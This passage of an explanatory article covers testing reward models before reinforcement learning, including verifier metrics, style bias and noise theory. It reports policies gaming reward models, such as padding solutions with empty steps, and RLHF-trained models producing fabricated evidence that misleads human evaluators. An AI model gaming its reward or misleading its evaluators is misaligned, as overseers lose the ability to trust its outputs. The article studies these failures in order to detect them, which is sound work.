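# Testing whether reward models can recognise correct reasoning before reinforcement learning

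## What is a reward model, and why test it before reinforcement learning?

A reward model is a model that scores the outputs of another model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, and adjusting it is called policy optimisation. The policy learns to produce whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Testing the reward model before reinforcement learning, on problems with known answers, measures how well its scores separate correct solutions from incorrect ones.

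Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can often check the final answer. But a developer who can check answers this way has less need of a reward model. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most setups for mathematics and code don't use one. Reward models matter more for proofs, explanations and other work that no simple program can grade. Testers use checkable problems as a substitute for that work because they can compare the reward model's scores with the correct answers.

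### One problem through the training loop

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) discusses a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. The bundle costs 16 dollars, so Tim pays 26 in total and saves 34. A language model wrote instead that the bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars, so Tim pays 18 and saves 42. Its arithmetic is right and its solution is as clearly written as a correct one, but it treats 10 dollars as the price of both services together, when the problem says "each". An ordinary reward model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1.

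Suppose the problem comes up during training and the policy samples a group of four solutions. One reaches 34, the fluent one reaches 42, and two collapse into nonsense. The scorer scores each solution. The algorithm then compares each score with the expected score for this problem, and the difference is the solution's advantage. It updates the policy so that the tokens (words and word fragments) of solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those of solutions with a negative advantage become less likely. The loop then starts again with new problems and the slightly changed policy.

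Two common algorithms differ mainly in how they make the comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional model, the value function, to predict the remaining reward at each token. The advantage is roughly the reward actually received minus that prediction. PPO also clips its updates, so once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a set fraction, training on the current batch stops increasing it.

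The value function is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it a heavy burden on memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to get rid of it. GRPO uses the group's own average score as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the score of solution *i*, *m* is the group's average score, *s* is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and every token of solution *i* receives the same advantage *A*ᵢ. If the scorer returns only 1 or 0, the four solutions to Tim's problem get the following advantages.

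| Solution | Scorer accepts only 34 | Scorer accepts 34 and 42 | Scorer accepts only 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, answer 34 | +1.73 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Fluent and wrong, answer 42 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Each nonsense attempt | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

In the middle column, the policy learns to avoid nonsense, but it learns to misread "each" exactly as fast as it learns to read it correctly. In the last column, it learns the misreading and unlearns the correct solution.

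If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When nearly all the scores agree, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages, as Lambert explains. This helps if the only accepted sample correctly solves a hard problem, but does harm if that sample is wrong. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 solutions per question, and by the formula a single accepted solution among 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, whether or not it is correct.

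Both algorithms can include a penalty for moving the policy too far from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* describes this penalty as the standard defence against over-optimising a reward model, but according to Lambert, people leave it out of many recent runs on reasoning tasks.

### Four kinds of scorer

An outcome reward model takes a problem and a whole solution and returns one score, usually an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The training labels for these models normally record only whether the final answer was right. The 0.999 for Tim's 42 came from an outcome reward model. Some outcome reward models make a prediction after every token and combine the predictions.

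A process reward model takes the same text, with the solution divided into steps, and scores each step. To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. On Tim's problem, step scores of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.95 would multiply to about 0.09, and the low second score would show where the mistake was.

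A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement before giving its verdict. The version that Zhang and colleagues trained writes a step-by-step check and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. For Tim's 42, the written check recomputed the bundle at 16 dollars, and the score was 0.0015. Zhang and colleagues, who built the method, picked this example. In another example from their paper, a solution contains an error in simplifying the equation of a line. The outcome reward model gave it 0.827 and the generative one gave it 0.438, which is better but not a firm rejection. Developers can also prompt an off-the-shelf language model to do this job, which is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Zhang and colleagues found that it usually does worse on reasoning than trained verifiers.

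The remaining kind is a rule that compares the solution with the known correct answer, called the reference answer. The rule extracts the final answer, often from a box that marks it, checks it against 34, and ignores the rest of the solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form for training with GRPO, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. For code, unit tests serve the same purpose. This kind overlaps with the generative kind, since a language-model judge can also receive a reference solution.

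| Scorer | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Problem and whole solution | One score |
| Process reward model | Problem and solution in steps | One score per step |
| Generative reward model | Problem and solution, sometimes a reference | A written judgement, then a verdict or score |
| Rule | Final answer and reference answer | 1 or 0 |

### Counting the errors

A verifier is anything that marks a solution correct or incorrect. A rule does this directly, but a reward model that returns a number needs a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the incorrect line equation, which scored 0.438, while a threshold of 0.4 would accept it. Each decision falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the solution is correct and whether the verifier accepts it.

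| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | True positive | False negative |
| Solution is incorrect | False positive | True negative |

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect TPR but the worst possible FPR. Youden's index, which is TPR minus FPR, bears on whether training favours correct solutions at all.

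Ranking accuracy measures how often the reward model scores the better solution above the worse one or ones, so it needs no threshold. It suits scores that have no natural scale, but it ignores the size of the difference between them. A reward model that gave 0.9995 to Tim's 34 and 0.999 to Tim's 42 would rank the pair correctly. But if it also gave the two nonsense attempts 0.1 each, GRPO would assign both fluent solutions an advantage of about +1 and reinforce the wrong one almost as strongly as the right one.

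### Correct answers and correct reasoning

So far, a solution has counted as "correct" if its final answer is 34. Suppose a solution calculates 20% of 20 dollars as 6, then subtracts 6 from 20 and gets 16. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is still 34. A rule that checks only the final answer accepts this flawed positive, although a teacher reading the working would reject it. The acceptance is a true positive if the test's labels describe answers and a false positive if they describe reasoning, so a reported TPR or FPR is ambiguous unless the tester states which the labels describe.

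Early work on trained verifiers already had this ambiguity. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K dataset, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would be labelled "correct". They then trained a verifier to predict the labels and used it to pick the best of 100 new solutions to each test problem. This improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Small verifiers worked surprisingly well on solutions from larger models, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers were often relying on coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly.

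A year later, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured answers and reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step, as judged by human annotators. Policies that learned from final answers alone made about as many final-answer errors as policies that imitated human solutions, 23.5% against 22.3%. But when an outcome reward model picked among the samples, trace error was 12.4% for the policies that learned from final answers and 4.4% for those that imitated human solutions. Using the reward model's scores instead of final answers alone in the reinforcement learning reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

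These trace figures are noisy. The 12.4% is an average over raters, and would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree on an error and 22.8% if one were enough. The direction of the result still needs explaining, because the outcome reward model was trained only on final answers. A shorter workshop paper on the same experiments, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, reported that the model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that the effect might be specific to their domain. A reward model's training labels therefore do not settle what it has learned to recognise, so researchers have to measure it.

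Lightman and colleagues collected far more human judgements of individual steps, releasing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions as the dataset PRM800K. They tested their reward models by best-of-N, sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems, against 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training sets, but step labels also did better in a smaller, controlled comparison. A solution again counted as correct if its final answer was right, so even this test of step-level scoring did not directly measure whether the steps were sound. Lightman and colleagues also did not train a policy on the scores.

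### Why the test comes first

Testing a reward model takes much less computation than reinforcement learning. Lambert cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented reasoning model whose developers extended their best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 graphics processors. Working out a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final runs. A developer can score a few thousand stored solutions by running the reward model over them once.

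Developers also may not notice a bad reward model during training. Average reward rises when the policy gets better at the task, but it rises just as smoothly when the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a small language model on competition mathematics, adding a process reward model's step scores to a reward for the correct answer. The policy learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one padded solution received a total reward of 146.42. It ended up less accurate than a policy trained on the correct-answer reward alone, even though the training objective included a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

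The problem arose partly because the step scores were added together. The process reward model scored some filler steps as low as 0.12, but every score was positive, so adding steps always raised the total reward. Gao and colleagues later reproduced the problem without any training by attaching nonsense steps to a correct solution, which increased its total reward. Anyone could have run that check before reinforcement learning began. During training, developers can track accuracy alongside reward if they have reference answers, but otherwise they may have only the reward curve to look at.

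The policy also learns from the reward model's errors. Search can expose these errors even without training. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's picks improved as it chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. Training compounds the problem. If Tim's 42 earns a positive advantage, the next group of samples will tend to contain more 42s, each of which earns the same reward again. Lightman and colleagues wrote that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

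The policy's solutions change as it learns, and *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy. It addresses this by repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh samples, mixed with 10% of older data. A test done before reinforcement learning can use only solutions that already exist, so a good result does not guarantee that the reward model will judge later ones well.

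## Why do reward models give high scores to fluent wrong answers?

Developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. The usual loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The formula has no term for correctness, so the model can lower the loss by rewarding any feature that is more common in the better responses, whether or not that feature makes them better.

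*RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the better responses are also the longer ones. A reward model can rank 80% of these pairs correctly just by counting tokens. By the formula, adding about 1.39 to the longer response's score cuts the average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50. Checking the logic could reduce the loss further, but is much harder to learn than counting.

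A reward model can learn to favour longer responses even if length did not affect the labellers' preferences. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a world in which preference depends only on the quality of the content, but a hidden factor makes responses both better and longer. The simulated reward model, a linear regression, receives the exact length but only a noisy estimate of the quality. It gave length a weight of about 0.53, which would have been zero with a perfect measurement of quality. Length helps predict the part of the quality that the noise hides, so surface clues improve a reward model's predictions more when it is bad at checking content. Length stops being a useful clue once a policy learns to write longer responses without improving them.

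Reward models for mathematics often learn from single solutions marked correct or incorrect, but they can take the same kind of shortcut. Many wrong solutions contradict themselves or break off, so a reward model can learn to score solutions by whether they are consistent and complete, without working out what the question requires. Tim's 42 has neither flaw, because its mistake shows up only when the solution is checked against the question.

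### Does the reward model use the question?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by altering the inputs to three process reward models and one outcome reward model, all for mathematics. In some tests they deleted the question, the first half of the steps, the last half of the steps, or everything in the solution except the boxed answer. In others they left the solution unchanged and either replaced the numbers in the question with random ones or swapped in the question from a different problem.

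They first measured how much the scores changed, using 32 solutions to each problem and the smallest of the reward models. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and it also changed the ranking of solutions least. Deleting all the steps changed the scores much more. Random numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K, where they had a larger effect than a different question did.

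Xu and colleagues then used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork reward models and 8 for the Llama ones. The Skywork baseline is higher because its solutions came from a stronger policy.

| Reward model | Single solution, no reward model | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
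|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork process, 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge the consistency of a solution instead of understanding the problem. The third and fourth columns partly support this, since every reward model kept most of its benefit without seeing the question. But the Skywork models had a benefit of only two or three points to begin with, and the Llama outcome model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points, more than a quarter.

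The last column fits less well with the idea that the question hardly matters. A reward model that ignored the question would do as well with a wrong question as with none, but the wrong question removed the Llama models' whole benefit. A good verifier should also produce large score changes like these, at least in part, because a correct solution to one problem is usually a wrong answer to another.

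A more likely explanation is that these reward models do compare the solution with the question, but only roughly. Solutions tend to repeat the question's numbers and setup, so deleting the question removes little information, while a wrong question creates an obvious mismatch. A rough comparison would catch a random number but would probably miss Tim's 42, which uses the right numbers. Xu and colleagues did not test such subtle misreadings.

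### When the wrong answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from style in chat, safety, code and mathematics. It tests nearly 40 reward models, most of them built for general preferences rather than specifically for checking mathematics.

For each of 529 mathematics problems, the language model GPT-4o wrote several solutions, and Liu and colleagues kept one with the correct final answer and one with an incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both, a reward model could not identify the correct solution by recognising a stronger writer's style. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each solution: a concise summary, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per problem. The correct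 solution has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the same style as the incorrect one in the three "normal" comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the three "hard" comparisons.

In one chat example, a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

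The next table gives accuracy averaged over all four domains for a selection of the models. Guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average accuracy, 70.1%, but it was right on only 28.4% of the hard comparisons in mathematics. This is worse than having no information, because a policy trained on such comparisons would learn to prefer the polished mistake. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does better when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. Developers therefore have to check which style a particular reward model favours, rather than assume that it favours long, formatted responses.

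Style may not explain the whole effect in mathematics. The concise solutions averaged about 320 tokens and the formatted ones 720, so the concise ones may have left out some of the working. Marking them down for missing working would be more justified than marking them down for style, but the reward model would still be giving the higher score to a wrong solution.

Scoring correctness separately does not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily on mathematics and code. The ratings separated clearly only on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from a harmful answer.

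Liu and colleagues also compared the benchmark accuracy of four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the performance of the four policies trained against them using PPO. The correlation with performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55 (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that does not control for style, it was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

That comparison favours RM-Bench only weakly. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three task areas, and points that share a reward model are not independent. With so little data, the gap between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. They did so because code tends to come in a uniform style, but the choice gave them some influence over the correlation.

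### Human approval has the same weakness

Sometimes the training labels favour fluent wrong answers. Many reward models learn from people's judgements, and people with limited time also rely on how an answer looks. A reward model that matched their judgements perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured those mistakes before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward stands in for human approval. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

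For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model specialised in judging such arguments and another against a reward model of general preferences. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so they instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

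| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of figures covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After training, the policies' wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and their wrong outputs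 misled people far less often.

These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so they could not tell whether the argument was true. During training, the policy was given so little of the passage that it could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design because human evaluators face the same limitation, but their paper does not mention this design choice.

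Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, used a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming policy, which had a milder version of the same fault because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

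The study is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. It is better evidence about reward models that cannot check an answer, because the one in the study could only score how convincing the argument sounded. The figures from before reinforcement learning also hold up against most of the criticism. The evaluators accepted more than 40% of those wrong answers even though they had the passage, so judgements like theirs would make poor training labels.

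### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

If reward models use surface clues in place of checks they cannot perform, models that are better at mathematics should also be better at judging it. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.83 between the two abilities across eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They measured mathematical ability by accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and judging ability on RewardMATH, where the model must pick the one correct solution out of ten.

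Du and colleagues, however, showed each model a solution's working and recorded the probability it assigned to the solution's final answer, rather than having it write a verdict. A model that solves problems well will tend to assign high probabilities to correct answers. This way of judging is therefore close to solving, and some of the correlation between the two is built in. With the same ability to solve the problems throughout, and against 10% for guessing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time by this method, 16.6% when the score was its probability of answering "Yes" to whether the solution was correct, and 13.3% when it had to give a numerical score.

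*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked, problem by problem, whether generative reward models could solve a problem and whether they could choose the better of two responses to it. On average, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging responses. But even on problems that a model had solved correctly, it chose the wrong response between 14.9% and 35.2% of the time, depending on the model.

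In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1, and the problem asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point on *y* = *f*(*x*). Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly. As a judge, however, it approved a response that halved the 4 instead of doubling it, arrived at (2, 2) and answered 4, and it rejected the response that used the same derivation as its own solution. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it every time, but here the model could do the mathematics and did not apply it when judging.

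Training can narrow this gap. Sun and colleagues made the model solve the problem before judging, and rewarded both the solution and the verdict. Its rate of wrong verdicts on problems it could solve fell from 37.3% to 21.1%, averaged over three benchmarks. Rewarding only the verdict lowered the rate to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%.

The link looks weaker still in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 11 judges could mark single answers correct or incorrect. Better solvers were again better judges overall. Lin and colleagues then calculated, for each judge, the correlation between solving a question and correctly judging an answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. The grade-school mathematics results, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.38,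 are shaky because the strongest judges solved nearly every problem, so there were few failures to compare.

Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to a bias towards approving answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, the share of answers the judges marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge with this bias does well on correct answers whether or not it knows the subject, but it also approves fluent wrong ones. Showing the judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved verdicts only for judges that got more than half the questions right, because a wrong reference can make a judge reject a correct answer.

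Judges do not strictly need to be able to solve a problem either. When Sun and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, both weak and strong solvers reached about 95% accuracy. Some problems, such as Sudoku, are also easier to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

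Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers overall, but they accepted more wrong solutions when the solutions were their own or came from a model in the same family. The more a solver's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more of the solver's mistakes the verifier accepted. A copy of the policy used to judge the policy's work is therefore likely to approve the mistakes the policy tends to make.

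How well a reward model catches errors depends on the policy's strength as well as its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but that their ability to catch incorrect ones had no predictable relationship with difficulty. That ability depended mainly on which model wrote the solution, because stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. This is one reason a reward model can go out of date as the policy improves during training, a problem *DeepSeekMath* warned about.

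## How do a reward model's errors change what the policy learns?

A reward model's errors can slow training, stop the policy from improving, or leave it worse than it started. The effect depends on how many errors there are and whether the policy can learn to cause them. If a verifier's errors are random, every incorrect solution has the same chance of passing, and the policy cannot raise that chance. A false positive is exploitable if a feature of the solution, such as a phrase or a layout, triggers it, because the policy can then earn more reward by producing that feature.

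### Why the sign of TPR minus FPR matters

For random errors there is a simple theory. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier that returns only 1 or 0. Suppose a share *p* of the policy's solutions to a problem are incorrect. The share of all solutions that the verifier accepts is then

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

where *J* is Youden's index, TPR minus FPR. Rewards of 1 and 0 with an average of *q* have a standard deviation of

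$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

By GRPO's formula, the average advantage of a correct solution in a large group is (TPR − *q*)/σ, which equals *Jp*/σ. The average advantage of an incorrect one is (FPR − *q*)/σ, which equals −*J*(1 − *p*)/σ. The gap between them is

$$\frac{Jp}{\sigma} + \frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Since σ is positive, the sign of *J* determines whether training favours correct or incorrect solutions. The table applies this to two verifiers on a problem where 70% of the policy's solutions are wrong.

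| | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | TPR 0.6, FPR 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Share of solutions accepted | 48% | 67% |
| Average advantage, correct solutions | +0.84 | −0.15 |
| Average advantage, incorrect solutions | −0.36 | +0.06 |
| Gap | +1.20 | −0.21 |

The verifier in the right-hand column accepts most correct solutions but a slightly larger share of incorrect ones, so training on its rewards makes the policy worse.

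On a harder problem, 95% of the solutions might be wrong. Of all solutions, the verifier with *J* = 0.6 then accepts 4.5% that are correct and 28.5% that are wrong, so 86% of its rewards go to wrong solutions. The theory still predicts learning, because learning depends on how often each kind of solution passes, not on which kind receives most of the rewards. An accepted solution has an advantage of +1.43 and a rejected one −0.70. Wrong solutions pass only 30% of the time, so their advantage averages −0.06, while correct ones pass 90% of the time and average +1.21.

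To predict the course of training, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution, with a single adjustable number, the log-odds of the incorrect one. An average update changes the log-odds in proportion to −*p*(1 − *p*)*J*/σ. A small change in the log-odds then changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the share of incorrect solutions changes over training time *t* at the rate

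$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If *J* is positive, *p* falls towards 0 and the policy learns to solve the problem. If *J* is zero, *p* does not tend to move. If *J* is negative, *p* rises towards 1 and the policy loses whatever ability it had. Progress is slow when *p* is near 0 or 1, because the policy then rarely produces both right and wrong solutions to compare. If the policy never solves the problem, *p* stays at 1 because training has no correct solution to reinforce.

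By this account, random errors with a positive *J* change how fast the policy learns but not its final result, which is where the paper's title comes from. The slowdown can still be large. When 70% of the solutions are wrong, a perfect verifier would have a gap of 2.18, so the policy learns about 55% as fast with the verifier whose gap is 1.20. When only 1% are wrong, the policy learns about a fifth as fast as it would with a perfect verifier, according to the equation. A developer with a fixed budget may have to stop training before the slower run catches up.

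The derivation uses averages over large groups, small updates and fresh samples from the current policy, and treats each problem separately. It also leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, *p* settles between the two extremes, at a level that depends on *J*, so errors do lower the final accuracy. The assumption that matters most for reward models is that all incorrect solutions to a problem have the same chance of passing.

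### A test with artificial errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program, then randomly flipped the results to set the TPR and FPR. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 updates, with eight solutions per problem and no penalty for drift. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

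| *J* | FPR | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted it would. A *J* of −0.1 was enough to destroy almost all of the policy's ability, although some of that loss may have come from responses that grew too long and automatically scored zero. The runs were too short to show whether policies trained with noisy rewards would eventually perform as well as the one trained with clean rewards.

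Of the two runs with *J* = 0.3, the one with false positives ended at lower accuracy. Rad and colleagues connect this with their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula implies the opposite, that the policy learns faster from a verifier without false negatives. The gap at the start of training explains the result better. With 87% of the solutions wrong, the verifier that rejects 70% of correct solutions accepts very little, so σ is small and the gap is about 1.56. The verifier that accepts 70% of incorrect solutions has a gap of only 0.68. In groups of eight, the first verifier's gap is still larger, but only by roughly 0.75 to 0.60, because many groups contain no accepted solution and provide no signal. By the same gap calculation, false negatives do more harm when the policy is mostly right.

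### How much random error can training tolerate?

In several experiments, policies have learned well from very noisy rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, inverting the rewards for every solution to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of the questions inverted, TPR is 0.6, FPR is 0.4 and *J* is 0.2 on average. Accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% inverted, *J* is zero, and training failed.

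Lv and colleagues also trained a policy without checking its answers, rewarding it each time it used one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy revisited its reasoning so many times that it ran out of space to answer. Checking the answers raised the peak by only 5.64 points. Inverting 40% of the rewards removed 3.83 of those points, so the small loss was about two-thirds of the gain from checking. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out reasoning habits from earlier training, which even solutions with wrong answers can contain. If so, their experiment with inverted rewards mainly shows that bad rewards can still bring out those habits, and is weaker evidence that a policy can learn something new from such rewards.

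Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the policy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when rewards were inverted on 30% of the questions. *J* was then 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning and note that it did poorly even with clean rewards. The theory was derived for GRPO and the experiments used PPO, so the result does not directly contradict the theory, but a developer could not have predicted the collapse from *J* alone.

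For code, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, with verifier errors that were redrawn throughout training. When each error affected a whole group of solutions, accuracy stayed within one point of the error-free run at up to 20% noise and within about two points at 30%. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping the results of 10% of individual solutions in that study lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had instead expected scattered errors to do little harm, so they inverted the results for whole questions.

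One likely reason for the difference is that scattered errors create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight solutions in a group are correct, their advantages are zero, and they stay at zero if the verifier wrongly rejects all eight. If it wrongly rejects just one, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The damage from a given average error rate can therefore depend on how the errors are distributed within groups.

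The effect of reward errors also depends on training conditions. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, both of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out clipping, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

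### Can random rewards improve a policy?

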